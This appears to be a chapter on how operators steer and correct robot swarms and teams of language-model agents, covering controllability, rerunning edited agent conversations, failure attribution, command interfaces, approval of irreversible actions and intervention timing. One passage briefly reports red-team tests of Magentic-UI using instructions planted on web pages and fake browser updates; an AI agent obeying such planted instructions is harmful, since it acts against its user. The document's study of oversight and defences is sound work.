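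### Where an input can reach

Whether a control is a lever depends partly on where it enters the system. Suppose three robots hover in a line, and each adjusts its height towards that of its neighbours. If their heights are x₁, x₂ and x₃, then

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁
dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₂)
dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃

The operator can push one robot up or down, which adds an input u to that robot's equation. The middle robot seems the obvious choice because it influences both of the others. But subtracting the third equation from the first gives

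d(x₁ − x₃)/dt = −(x₁ − x₃),

and u does not appear in it. Pushing the middle robot pulls the outer two equally, so it cannot affect the difference between them. If the robots start at 12, 10 and 8 metres, the gap of 4 metres between the outer two shrinks to about 1.5 metres after one unit of time, whatever the operator does.

If the input goes to robot 1 instead, the equation becomes

d(x₁ − x₃)/dt = −(x₁ − x₃) + u.

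A constant input of 4 would now keep the gap at 4 metres, although all three robots would gradually climb. The operator could bring the robots to any three heights with a suitable sequence of inputs to robot 1. Control theorists call the system controllable from robot 1 but not from robot 2.

The same asymmetry limits what an operator can learn by watching one robot. With the robots at 12, 10 and 8 metres, the middle one stays at 10 because its neighbours pull it equally in opposite directions. It would also stay at 10 if all three were at 10, so an operator who sees only the middle robot can never tell these cases apart. An operator watching robot 1 can tell immediately, because it starts to descend in the first case and stays still in the second. The operator can calculate robot 2's height from robot 1's height and rate of change (x₂ = x₁ + dx₁/dt), then calculate x₃ from how x₂ changes.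 The whole system is therefore observable from robot 1, at least with accurate measurements, but small errors in x₁ would produce larger ones in the estimate of x₃.

A team of language-model agents can have a similar problem. If an orchestrator forwards the same correction to two agents that have made different assumptions, both may change and still disagree. But unlike a push on the middle robot, a message can address each agent separately, so the operator can work around the problem.

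Controllability means only that some sequence of inputs would work. Those inputs may be too large or take too long for a drone operator, whose commands have a fixed size and must be given before the collective commits.

### How many commands are enough

In the earlier example of the original decision model, target A is worth 1.0 and has 20 supporters, with a recruitment probability of 0.10. Target B is worth 0.8 and has 40 supporters, with a recruitment probability of 0.16. The "investigate" command of Cody and colleagues adds ten supporters to a target, and the table shows what happens when the operator uses it on A. The last two columns also account for inhibition, but not for discovery, abandonment or travel.

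| Commands | Supporters of A | Recruitment to A | Recruitment to B | Drones A gains per unit of time | Drones B gains per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 17.6 | 11.2 |

It takes two commands to make A recruit faster than B. The first removes almost all of B's advantage in growth but leaves B ahead, so an operator who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the command didn't work.

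To see in advance which input would change the outcome, the operator needs to know the value of each target, the collective's support for each, how many drones are uncommitted and how many each command moves. The icon display provides most of these, but the operator has to combine shades of green with figures from separate windows. A preview beside the command could do the arithmetic: "A recruits at 0.10 and B at 0.16. One command would raise A to 0.15, and two would raise it to 0.20."

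The preview would also have to use the right decision rule. With A at 350 metres and B at 150, two commands might still be too few under the original model because trips to A take longer. Under the bias-reducing model, A already recruits faster than B and may need no help. The figures would also go out of date while the operator works through the menus, because B keeps recruiting.

### Explaining a decision by comparison

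Someone who asks why a collective is choosing B usually wants to know why it is choosing B rather than A. A contrastive explanation gives the differences that favoured B. For example, although B is worth less than A, it has twice as many supporters and they return more often. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as that A would recruit faster than B if it had 33 supporters instead of 20.

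The counterfactual is closer to what the operator needs, but it can still describe a change nobody can make. "If A were 150 metres from the hub" may be true but is useless, and even "13 more supporters" doesn't match any command. An interface should therefore search the available commands and report the smallest change that works, which here is two "investigate" commands.

Explanations that change one thing at a time fail when several parts of the system can each produce the same outcome on their own. Suppose two agents each wrongly mark a supplier as too slow, and the orchestrator drops any supplier with at least one such mark. Removing only one mark leaves the supplier excluded, so testing each mark alone would suggest that neither matters, even though removing both brings the supplier back. If the orchestrator instead required two marks, removing either one would bring the supplier back,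 and each agent would appear fully responsible under the same test.

In a drone collective, removing one supporter of option B would rarely change the decision, because other supporters would go on recruiting. This does not show that B's supporters had no effect. Designers can test inputs in combination, but ten suspect messages have 1,023 possible combinations, so they have to choose groups that are likely to matter together, such as all the messages that repeat the same price.

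### Editing the messages of an agent team

AGDebugger, a tool from Microsoft, lets people try such changes on teams of language-model agents. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five of the company's developers about working with agent teams. The developers had trouble following the agents' conversations, which often ran to 50 or 100 messages and which they read afterwards as one long text file. They also wanted to pause a team and return it to the last point where it was making progress. Instead, they had to restart the whole task to test a change, and the original error did not always come back.

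AGDebugger displays the messages in order and lets the user pause the team, step through one message at a time, or send a new message to one agent or all of them. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so the user can return to any earlier message, edit it if they wish, and let the team continue from there. The tool keeps the original conversation and draws the new one beside it as a branch, so the user can see where the two diverge.

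AGDebugger's saved states are only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, it records the page's address and scroll position, but it cannot restore the website itself. It also cannot take back an email that an agent has sent.

Fourteen people tested the tool on two tasks that a team of five agents had failed. One was to find the 1977 New York Yankees player with the most walks and report his number of at bats. The other was to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages.

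Six of the participants looked for errors in both runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version without resets or the overview of branches for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They typically spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they made an edit. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit and reset messages.

The other eight participants each received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one team of agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two participants got the right answer. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table first. Both had edited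 messages near the beginning of the conversation.

The participants still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, and Epperson and colleagues report that it helped participants understand why the agents went wrong. Understanding an error is useful, but much easier than fixing it. Some edits failed because the participants did not know how the agents worked. For example, the browsing agent could perform only one action per instruction, so a sensible request to visit three websites could not succeed. None of the participants changed the agents' settings, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

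Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a new result might come from the edit or from chance. An edit can also take several messages to show any effect. The study did not test the same edit repeatedly, so it can't show how much the edits contributed to the two successes.

### Rerunning as an experiment

Rerunning a team from an edited message is an experiment with one condition missing. The operator also needs to know how often the team would succeed from the same point without the edit. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, supply this comparison. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, where a program can restore any earlier state exactly and check the final result. Another model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The original agent then continues five times from the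 new action and five times from its own original action:

effect of the edit = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Comparing against unchanged reruns makes a large difference. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs that seldom succeeded when restarted from an early point. When they restarted these runs from random steps without changing anything, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

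In one of these failures, an agent had paid a customer's refunds but had not sent the required email correctly. Seven models replaced the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed the refund just before the email, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the original refund. Someone who compared the refund edit only with the original failed run would conclude that it made no difference, when it had probably made things worse.

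Repeating an edited run a few times does not replace comparing it with unedited reruns. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a suspected cause by editing an orchestrator's plan or instruction and rerunning the team three times, and counts the cause as confirmed if at least two runs succeed. If unedited reruns succeeded 27.7% of the time, an edit with no effect would pass this test about 19% of the time. Canale and Soulis cite another set of failures in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9%, and at that rate such an edit would pass 1.4% of the time. The operator therefore has to measure how often unedited reruns succeed on the task at hand.

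An edit can also fail because the agents do not carry it out. Ma and colleagues classed 29% to 67% of their tests as inconclusive, depending on the tasks, and found that agents often had not followed the new instruction. One instruction was to jump to the end of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll one page at a time. After the team added a command for jumping to the end and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to the orchestrator's messages could solve three of the inconclusive cases. An interface should therefore report whether the agents followed an edit separately from whether the task succeeded.

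The restored state may be wrong as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions instead of a language model to remove one source of variation. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and saving and restoring it removed every difference.

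The final grade was the same in every case, so the error would have been easy to miss. An operator can avoid part of the problem by restoring both the edited and unedited runs from the same saved state, instead of comparing the edited run with the original. If the environment contains chance events, each version needs several runs.

Editing a message also does not undo earlier actions. If an agent deleted a file and the operator changes a later message to say that the file is still there, the agent continues with false information. To find out what would have happened without the deletion, the operator has to restart from a point before it.

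### Naming the agent and step responsible

Reading a long log to find a place to edit takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, named the task automated failure attribution and released Who&When, a set of failed runs in which experts marked the agent and step responsible.

"Responsible" has more than one definition, however. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow Who&When in defining the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose one agent misreads a price, and another agent that could have caught the mistake approves the final report without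 checking it. Under the Who&When definition, the misreading is responsible, and it is the place to prevent the problem next time. Under the other definition, the approval is responsible because the team could still have recovered until then.

The best recent results on Who&When are far from reliable. Its logs average about 52 steps for a hand-built team and about nine for automatically assembled teams. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the logs and asked them directly what caused the failure. Liao and colleagues instead trace how errors pass from step to step, then ask a model whether correcting each suspected error would have made the task succeed.

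| | Agent, longer logs | Step, longer logs | Agent, shorter logs | Step, shorter logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues' results for the longer logs are all multiples of 1/28. They probably tested only 28 of these logs, so the small differences between models mean little. More elaborate methods also seem to bring only modest gains. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten existing methods with newer models. Their own method improved on the best of these by 1.84% to 3.26%, though it used far less text.

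Reported accuracy is much higher on artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the step where each failure began is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program on the wording of such logs, and it found the right step in 90.86% of cases. The same approach found it in only 27.06% of natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Some of the gap arises because the artificial logs had about six candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27. The program also had far more artificial examples to learn from, and inserted errors may have recognisable wording. For an operator dealing with natural failures, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

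Some of the apparent mistakes are disagreements about the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and found the marked step uncertain in 14. GPT-5 named the marked step 53% of the time in the clear cases and 7% in the uncertain ones. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked 289 logs and differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web instead of writing code, while another accepts that decision and blames a later bug. The paper argues that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by allowing only one answer.

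An operator can use an imperfect attribution to decide whose messages to read first, since the models name the right agent much more often than the right step. When choosing an edit, the operator can use a step that doesn't match the label, as long as changing it works. In the tests by Canale and Soulis, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points with a single replacement action, although the differences between models were not statistically significant. Corrections at the step that most other models had chosen raised the success rate by 48.1 points on average, and corrections at other steps raised it by 30.5.

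## Turning the operator's intention into a command

An operator who knows which change would help still has to get it to the right members in a form they can act on.

### Four ways to control a swarm

Kolling and colleagues divide the methods researchers have tried into four kinds, which one system can combine. In the simplest, the operator switches the swarm between ready-made behaviours, such as dispersing or gathering at one point. The messages are occasional and only have to name the behaviour, so they put little strain on the radio link. Each robot that receives one starts following different rules and handles obstacles and spacing itself. The method fails if no available behaviour suits the task, or if the operator misreads what the swarm is doing and switches at a bad moment. It also gives little precision unless the operator can address part of the swarm, and groups that follow different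 behaviours may then get in each other's way.

The operator can instead keep the behaviour and change its parameters, such as the distance at which robots move apart. This message is also short, but its effect is hard to predict because it depends on how all the robots respond to one another. In one simulated system, each aircraft has four "personality" settings. The operator can also mark regions as likely or unlikely to contain targets, but an aircraft's conformity setting affects whether it follows these suggestions. In another design, the operator specifies a property of the whole swarm, such as its radius, and software works out the settings for each robot. Kolling and colleagues found no user studies of either system, and report that designers usually fix the parameters before an operator is involved.

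A third method is to alter the robots' environment, usually with virtual markers. The operator might place a beacon that directs nearby robots, or a virtual pheromone that fades like an ant's scent trail. The robots keep their original rules and react when they come within range, so the command can reach robots whose positions the operator doesn't know. In one simulation, operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots. The operator's effort depends more on the size of the area than on the number of robots. However, the operator has to anticipate which robots will pass by, and a forgotten beacon keeps affecting them after it is no longer needed.

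Finally, the operator can steer one or more leader robots and let their influence spread from neighbour to neighbour. In a small study, a swarm guided this way found radiation sources significantly better than one working without an operator. In other experiments, operators had better control when robots could recognise a leader and follow its heading than when the leader only shifted the average heading of its neighbours, although the second arrangement worked better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate. Continuous steering requires a fast radio link and much of the operator's attention, and the operator has to allow for how the rest of the swarm will respond to the leader.

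### How many robots a command reaches, and for how long

*Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off between span, the number of swarm members the operator influences, and persistence, how long the operator keeps influencing them. An operator who influences few members may need a long time to change the group, or may be unable to change it at all.

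They measured this with eight people who turned simulated flocks of 100 robots by moving a point that attracted some of them. The flock turned at an average of 2.96 degrees per second when the point attracted 40 robots, and 4.94 when it attracted 70. The time needed, in seconds, for a turn of e degrees was roughly

40 robots: 10.5 + 0.172e
70 robots: 4.6 + 0.135e

A 5-degree correction would therefore take about 11 seconds with 40 robots and 5 with 70, while a 60-degree turn would take about 21 and 13 seconds. Using 70 robots instead of 40 saves the largest share of time on small corrections, where it more than halves the time.

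This definition of persistence measures how long the operator spends on the interaction, but a command can stay in force after the operator has moved on. When the operator steers a leader, the command lasts about as long as the interaction. A beacon takes a moment to place but may affect passing robots for the rest of the mission. This saves effort if the instruction is right but prolongs the damage if it is wrong.

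### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), compared a beacon with a command that applies only to the robots selected. Thirty-two people directed simulated robots to find people who appeared at random and to stay near them while collecting information, which decayed if no robot was close enough. Both groups of participants could use the same seven behaviours, including stopping, moving to a point, spreading out and wandering at random. One group drew a rectangle around some robots and chose a behaviour for them. The other placed beacons that gave a behaviour to any robot within range. After 25 minutes of training, participants completed seven missions of five minutes each. The averages for missions with 100 robots were:

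| | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Commands per mission | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected per command | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacon users changed the behaviour of far more robots with fewer commands than the selection group, but scored lower. Those whose beacons affected more robots tended to do worse (r = −0.45), while the selection group showed no such pattern. Kolling and colleagues suggest that beacons need more training because a mistaken beacon keeps affecting robots. Training may not be enough, since when two people who had helped build the system tried both methods, they collected a larger share of the available information with selection in six of seven missions.

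The gap between selection and beacons seemed to grow with the size of the swarm, though the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. On the two maps where swarm size varied, the scores estimated from fitted lines were nearly equal at 50 robots (693 for selection and 686 for beacons) but well apart at 200 (571 and 466).

The study shows that selection was a better way to give these commands than beacons, but it doesn't show that giving them was better than letting the robots wander at random. On the open map, robots that wandered at random collected 64% of the information, compared with 49% for selection and 38% for beacons, so an operator who gave no commands would have beaten both groups there. On the three maps with the most complicated obstacles, neither method differed significantly from random wandering.

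Beacons may also be better suited to tasks other than foraging. Patel, Xu and Pinciroli found in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* that marking a goal in the environment worked better than directing individual robots when a swarm had to carry objects. One possible reason is that an object's destination usually stays the same while the robots carry it, whereas the foraging operators had to keep responding to new targets.

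### Investigate, abandon and decide

The interface of Cody and colleagues for the four-collective task has only three commands, which move drones from one state of the decision process to another:

| Command | What it changes | When the interface refuses it | Can the operator cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Ten uncommitted drones (5%) start to favour the target | The target is out of range | No |
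| Abandon | Supporters in the hub become uncommitted, and the collective ignores the target from then on | Fewer than two drones favour the target | Yes |
| Decide | Two drones (1%) commit to the target | Less than 30% of the collective favours it | No |

The "Investigate" command increases support for a target only once. Starting from no support, it takes six commands to reach 60 drones (30%), assuming that none of them drop the target and no others join. The command may also take longer to complete late in a decision. If 50 uncommitted drones are left, only about five are in the hub to receive the order immediately.

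"Decide" changes the fewest drones directly but has the largest effect, because committed drones commit others on contact. Under the original and bias-reducing models, a collective commits by itself at about the level of support that makes the command available, so the command mostly speeds up a decision or settles a contest between two well-supported targets. Under the baseline model, the operator has to use the command to complete the decision.

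The refusals stop operators from sending a collective beyond its range or ordering a decision before it has explored. This is sensible when the operator has less information than the drones, but it can delay an operator who has more. Suppose the operator learns by radio that people are trapped at a target with 10% support. The operator would have to send four "investigate" commands, or wait for the drones to recruit enough others, before the interface accepted "decide". A designer could let the operator override this limit in an emergency and have the interface warn that the collective has not finished exploring.

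When the interface rejects a command, it displays an error message so the operator knows that the command had no effect. It adds accepted commands to the command log, where the light beside an "investigate" command turns from green to red once ten drones have acknowledged the command. If the light stays green for a long time, too few uncommitted drones may be reaching the hub.

A red light confirms that the drones received the order but not that the target is now winning. To check that, the operator has to look at the target's support, and the log gives no earlier figure to compare it with. The interface also removes a collective's log entries once the collective reaches a decision, which is when an operator might want to work out which commands helped.

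Cancellation has limits too. If an operator cancels an "abandon" order, drones can support the target again, but those that have already dropped it do not automatically return. An operator who regrets an "investigate" command cannot withdraw just those ten drones. The closest option is to abandon the target, which also releases every drone that supported it before the command.

### Changing a plan by hand or in words

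Operators of language-model agents can write commands in ordinary English instead of choosing from a fixed list, but a model then has to interpret them. AMBIPOM, the prototype by He and colleagues, displays a plan as a graph of subtasks. People can type feedback on the whole plan or on selected subtasks, or they can edit the graph directly. Direct edits can be low-level, such as deleting an arrow or giving a subtask to another agent, or high-level, such as merging several subtasks or splitting one in two.

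If P is the current plan, S the selected part and P′ the new plan, the main options are:

Direct edit: P′ = apply(P, edit)
Feedback on the whole plan: P′ = planner(P, feedback)
Feedback on a part: P′ = planner(S, feedback), joined to the unchanged rest of P

The "apply" function is an ordinary program that makes exactly the change requested, and the same edit to the same plan always gives the same result. The planner is a language model that reinterprets the request each time. If an operator asks it to "check the prices more carefully", it might add a second source, split the price search into smaller steps or rewrite the whole plan. When feedback applies to only part of the plan, the program keeps the rest unchanged, but the model still decides how to change that part. AMBIPOM also has an intermediate option, in which a model works out how to merge or split the selected subtasks and the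 program makes the change.

A direct edit makes the new plan predictable, but not necessarily the final result. Deleting a subtask can leave a later one without the information it needs, and the agents that carry out the plan are themselves language models.

In the user study, 13 people from an industry research lab each repaired four plans with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version that offered only basic edits and feedback on the whole plan. They reached the right answer in 33 of 52 tasks with AMBIPOM and 37 of 52 with the simpler version, taking just over eight minutes on average with each. Participants found direct editing less mentally demanding with AMBIPOM (3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4). He and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the sample is too small to show that AMBIPOM's extra commands did harm, but the results give no sign that the commands led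 to better plans.

With the simpler version, participants rated direct edits 6.4 out of 7 for matching their intentions and written feedback 5.6, although feedback took less effort. One participant compared feedback on the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin parts that already worked. Yet nobody preferred manual editing overall. People often used feedback for a large change and then repaired the details by hand. In 169 of their 178 messages, they used free text much like a list of fixed commands, telling the planner what to do, for example to split a subtask, instead of describing what was wrong.

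He and colleagues also built a benchmark that tests how well a planner follows such instructions. They altered 200 good plans in known ways to create 1,150 faulty ones, then told the planner to reverse each change. When the planner rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97% of the other subtasks unchanged on average for every type of repair. The participant's fear therefore seems exaggerated for instructions that name the exact subtasks to change, as these did, but a vaguer request might cause more unintended changes.

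Limiting what the planner could change often made the repair worse. For the mathematics problems, He and colleagues ran the repaired plans and checked the answers:

| Repair needed | Rewrite the whole plan | Rewrite the selected part | Rewrite the part after seeing the whole plan | Write a list of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a subtask | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Reword a subtask | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
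| Change the agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Average of all five types | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

These figures leave out revisions that did not produce a valid plan, including 53 of the 250 lists of edits. Rewording a subtask worked well with every method, because it changes little else. But adding or merging subtasks also requires connecting them correctly to the rest of the plan, which was missing when the planner received only the selected part. In a list of edits, each edit depended on the result of the previous ones, so an early mistake could spoil the rest.

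The prototype used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer planners make fewer mistakes. When He and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini produced only five. A better planner should also follow feedback more accurately, but an ambiguous request will still have more than one reasonable interpretation. The paper therefore recommends that the system preview each proposed change on the graph and warn the user about missing inputs before applying it.

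### Taking over and approving actions

Plans often need to change after work has begun, when some actions can no longer be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people intervene before work starts, while it is under way and just before an action. Its orchestrator first proposes a list of steps, each assigned to an agent. The user can edit the steps, comment on them or request another plan, and the agents start only once the user accepts a plan. Unlike AMBIPOM, Magentic-UI has its orchestrator write an updated plan after the user's edits, so even a direct edit passes through a language model and the user has to check the new version before accepting it.

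While the agents work, the user can pause them, send an instruction or take control of the browser. When the user takes control, the interface confirms this and prompts them to describe any changes, so that the agents do not continue with outdated information about the page. The agents can also hand work to the user, whom the software treats as another member of the team, but they are instructed to ask for the user's help only after the other agents have tried and failed.

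Before an agent acts, a safeguard checks whether the action needs approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. For example, the system always requires approval for uploading a file and never for scrolling. Clicking a button can have almost any effect, so a separate language model uses the context to determine whether a click needs approval.

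To measure the value of this help, Mozannar and colleagues had language models play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, coding and reading files. The agents answered 30.3% correctly by themselves, 42.6% with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that had notes on how to solve each task. With the user that had notes, the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But that user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agents had not produced one, so part of the gain did not come from guiding them. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound because real users can intervene without being asked, but real users seldom have written solutions to the tasks they delegate.

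Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI on the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also used. They gave it 74.6 out of 100 for usability, although only five said they would like to use it frequently. Ten changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. One complained that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and did not adapt to an added option. Four wanted to go back to a completed step, change something and continue from there.

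Participants generally liked being asked for approval before payments, but six thought it unnecessary when the agent was adding an item to a basket. Three were annoyed at having to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting, since someone who stops an agent from buying the wrong ticket usually wants to tell it which one to buy.

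The team also tested 24 attacks, including requests to read private security keys, fake browser updates and instructions planted on web pages. None succeeded with the default safeguards. This is encouraging, but the same team designed the defences and the attacks, so the result is weak evidence about attacks it did not foresee. According to Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* page, a later version runs its browser in a small virtual machine, separate from the user's computer. This can limit damage to the computer, but it cannot reverse a payment to a shop.

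### Requirements for a good command

A command can reach the wrong members, fail to be accepted, have no useful effect or do something the operator regrets. The interface can help with each of these problems.

The interface should show the operator what a command will affect before they send it. Selecting robots marks the ones that will receive the command, but the number of robots a beacon will affect depends on which ones pass by later. If an operator shortens the delivery limit for agents that are comparing suppliers, the interface could list the subtasks this would change, including any the agents have already finished.

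Accepting a command involves more than one stage. The drone interface shows separately when it has refused a command, when the command is in progress, and when ten drones have acknowledged it. An orchestrator's reply that it will apply the new limit is weaker evidence of acceptance than those acknowledgments, so the interface could instead show the revised instruction beside each agent that has received it.

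The operator also needs to see whether the command had an effect. A log entry for "investigate" might read "Target 4: 20 supporters before, 34 now". Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so the log could also show how fast support was growing before the command. For a change of plan, the interface should show both which subtasks the planner has rewritten and which ones the agents have redone.

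An interface can let the operator cancel an order still in force, as with "abandon", or restore an earlier plan with an undo button, as in AMBIPOM. Neither necessarily reverses what the members have already done. When an action cannot be reversed, the check has to come before it. Magentic-UI therefore requires approval before irreversible actions, and the drone interface makes "decide", which the operator cannot cancel, its hardest command to use.

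## When to intervene and how much

An operator can choose the right command but give it at the wrong time, or give so many commands that the system never settles into stable behavior. The best time to intervene depends on what the system would do otherwise.

### When waiting is faster

Suppose x is a swarm's position along a line, and the swarm closes the distance to its goal g at a rate of 0.1 per second:

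dx/dt = −0.1(x − g)

The swarm is at 10 and heading for −10 when the mission changes and requires it to come within 0.1 of 0. If the operator changes the goal to 0 at once, the position after t seconds is 10e^(−0.1t), which takes ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 seconds, to fall to 0.1. If the operator waits, the position is −10 + 20e^(−0.1t), which reaches 0 after ln(2)/0.1, or about 7 seconds. If the operator changes the goal to 0 at that moment, the swarm stays there.

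Waiting works because the swarm moves faster the farther it is from its goal. Under the old order, it starts at 2 units per second and is still moving at 1 when it passes 0, whereas under the new order it would start at 1 and keep slowing down.

To define the effect formally, let T(s) be the total time from the change of mission until the system has reached the new goal for good, if the operator gives the command after s seconds. The system shows neglect benevolence if

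T(s) < T(0) for some s > 0,

and the best moment for the command is the s that makes T(s) smallest. In the example:

| Wait before the command | Total time |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 46 s |
| 5 s | 36 s |
| 6 s | 29 s |
| 7 s | 7 s |
| 8 s | 31 s |
| 10 s | 43 s |
| 12 s | 49 s |

The operator gets the full benefit only by intervening during a window of about 0.2 seconds, although waiting 5 or 10 seconds is still better than acting at once. After 12 seconds, the operator would have done better to act at once. Waiting helps only because the old goal lies beyond the new one. If the swarm had been heading for 20, every second of delay would have taken it further from 0.

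Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment (*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, 2014). They argue that people have a limited ability to estimate this moment and that software could do it for them. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues compared people's timing with the optimum in a task where a swarm had to change from one shape to another (*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, 2015). People learned to come close to the best timing. Displays could improve their performance by showing the consensus variables, which are the quantities on which the robots gradually agree. In the example above, a display might show x as a marker sliding along a scale, with the new goal marked on it.

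### Acting on old information

For robots that work independently, designers usually ask about neglect tolerance, or how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance suffers. They therefore treat neglect as something to minimize. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) looked for cases where neglect improves performance, using a task in which 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find hidden targets.

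When an operator ordered a new heading, each robot read it with a random error. The robots then reduced these errors by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Each new order brought the errors back, so the swarm never settled if an operator kept adjusting the heading. Every participant completed one mission without delay, one with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, and one with the same delay and a predictive display. With the delay, operators waited 20 seconds to see a command take effect.

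| | No delay | Delay | Delay and predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay made people give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better as a result. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence, but the support is indirect because they did not vary how long operators waited. With the delay alone, people still found significantly fewer targets, so the better cohesion did not make up for steering with outdated information.

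The predictive display extended each robot's current path up to 20 seconds ahead, stopping at the point where the operator's latest command would take effect. It therefore showed what the swarm would do without that command, and the operator had to imagine the command's effect. Even so, most of the drop in targets found under delay disappeared, and the remaining difference from the no-delay condition was not statistically significant. With 21 participants, that result does not prove the display removed the whole loss.

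Operators also differed in how often they told the robots to space themselves out and keep together. Those who gave this command more frequently covered more ground but had less control over the heading than those who seldom gave it, because the robots' adjustments disturbed their agreement on the heading. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so there may be no single best frequency for this task.

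### When waiting lets a mistake grow

In a best-of-n decision, waiting is more dangerous because a target's early lead tends to grow. Suppose the wrong target's lead doubles every minute, and two "investigate" commands would cancel it now. Canceling it would take four commands a minute later and eight a minute after that. Once the collective has committed, no number of commands would be enough to reverse the decision.

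Acting early is also risky because, in the first minute, the drones may not have found the best target and the displayed values still fluctuate. An operator who waits learns more about which target to support but has less influence over the choice. The importance of this tradeoff depends on how often the collective would choose well unaided.

Cody and colleagues tested this in the icon-display experiment described earlier, where the same 28 people also supervised the collectives under the original model, with five minutes of practice before each trial. The results for all three models were:

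| | Original | Bias-reducing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 78.6% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Correct, easy decisions | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Correct, difficult decisions | 56.3% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Minutes per decision | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Commands per decision per minute | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Interventions per operator | 4.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Projection questions correct | 78.6% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
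| Time pressure (part of the workload score) | 11.6 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

On easy decisions the models were equally accurate, so the original model was the best choice because it was faster. On difficult ones, operators greatly improved the original model's accuracy, which was only 6.8% in simulations without an operator. They did this partly by slowing it down, from 3.2 to 4.2 minutes per decision. They used the same three commands to speed up the bias-reducing model, cutting its time on difficult decisions from 5.8 to 4.7 minutes while raising its accuracy from 64.0% to 81.4%.

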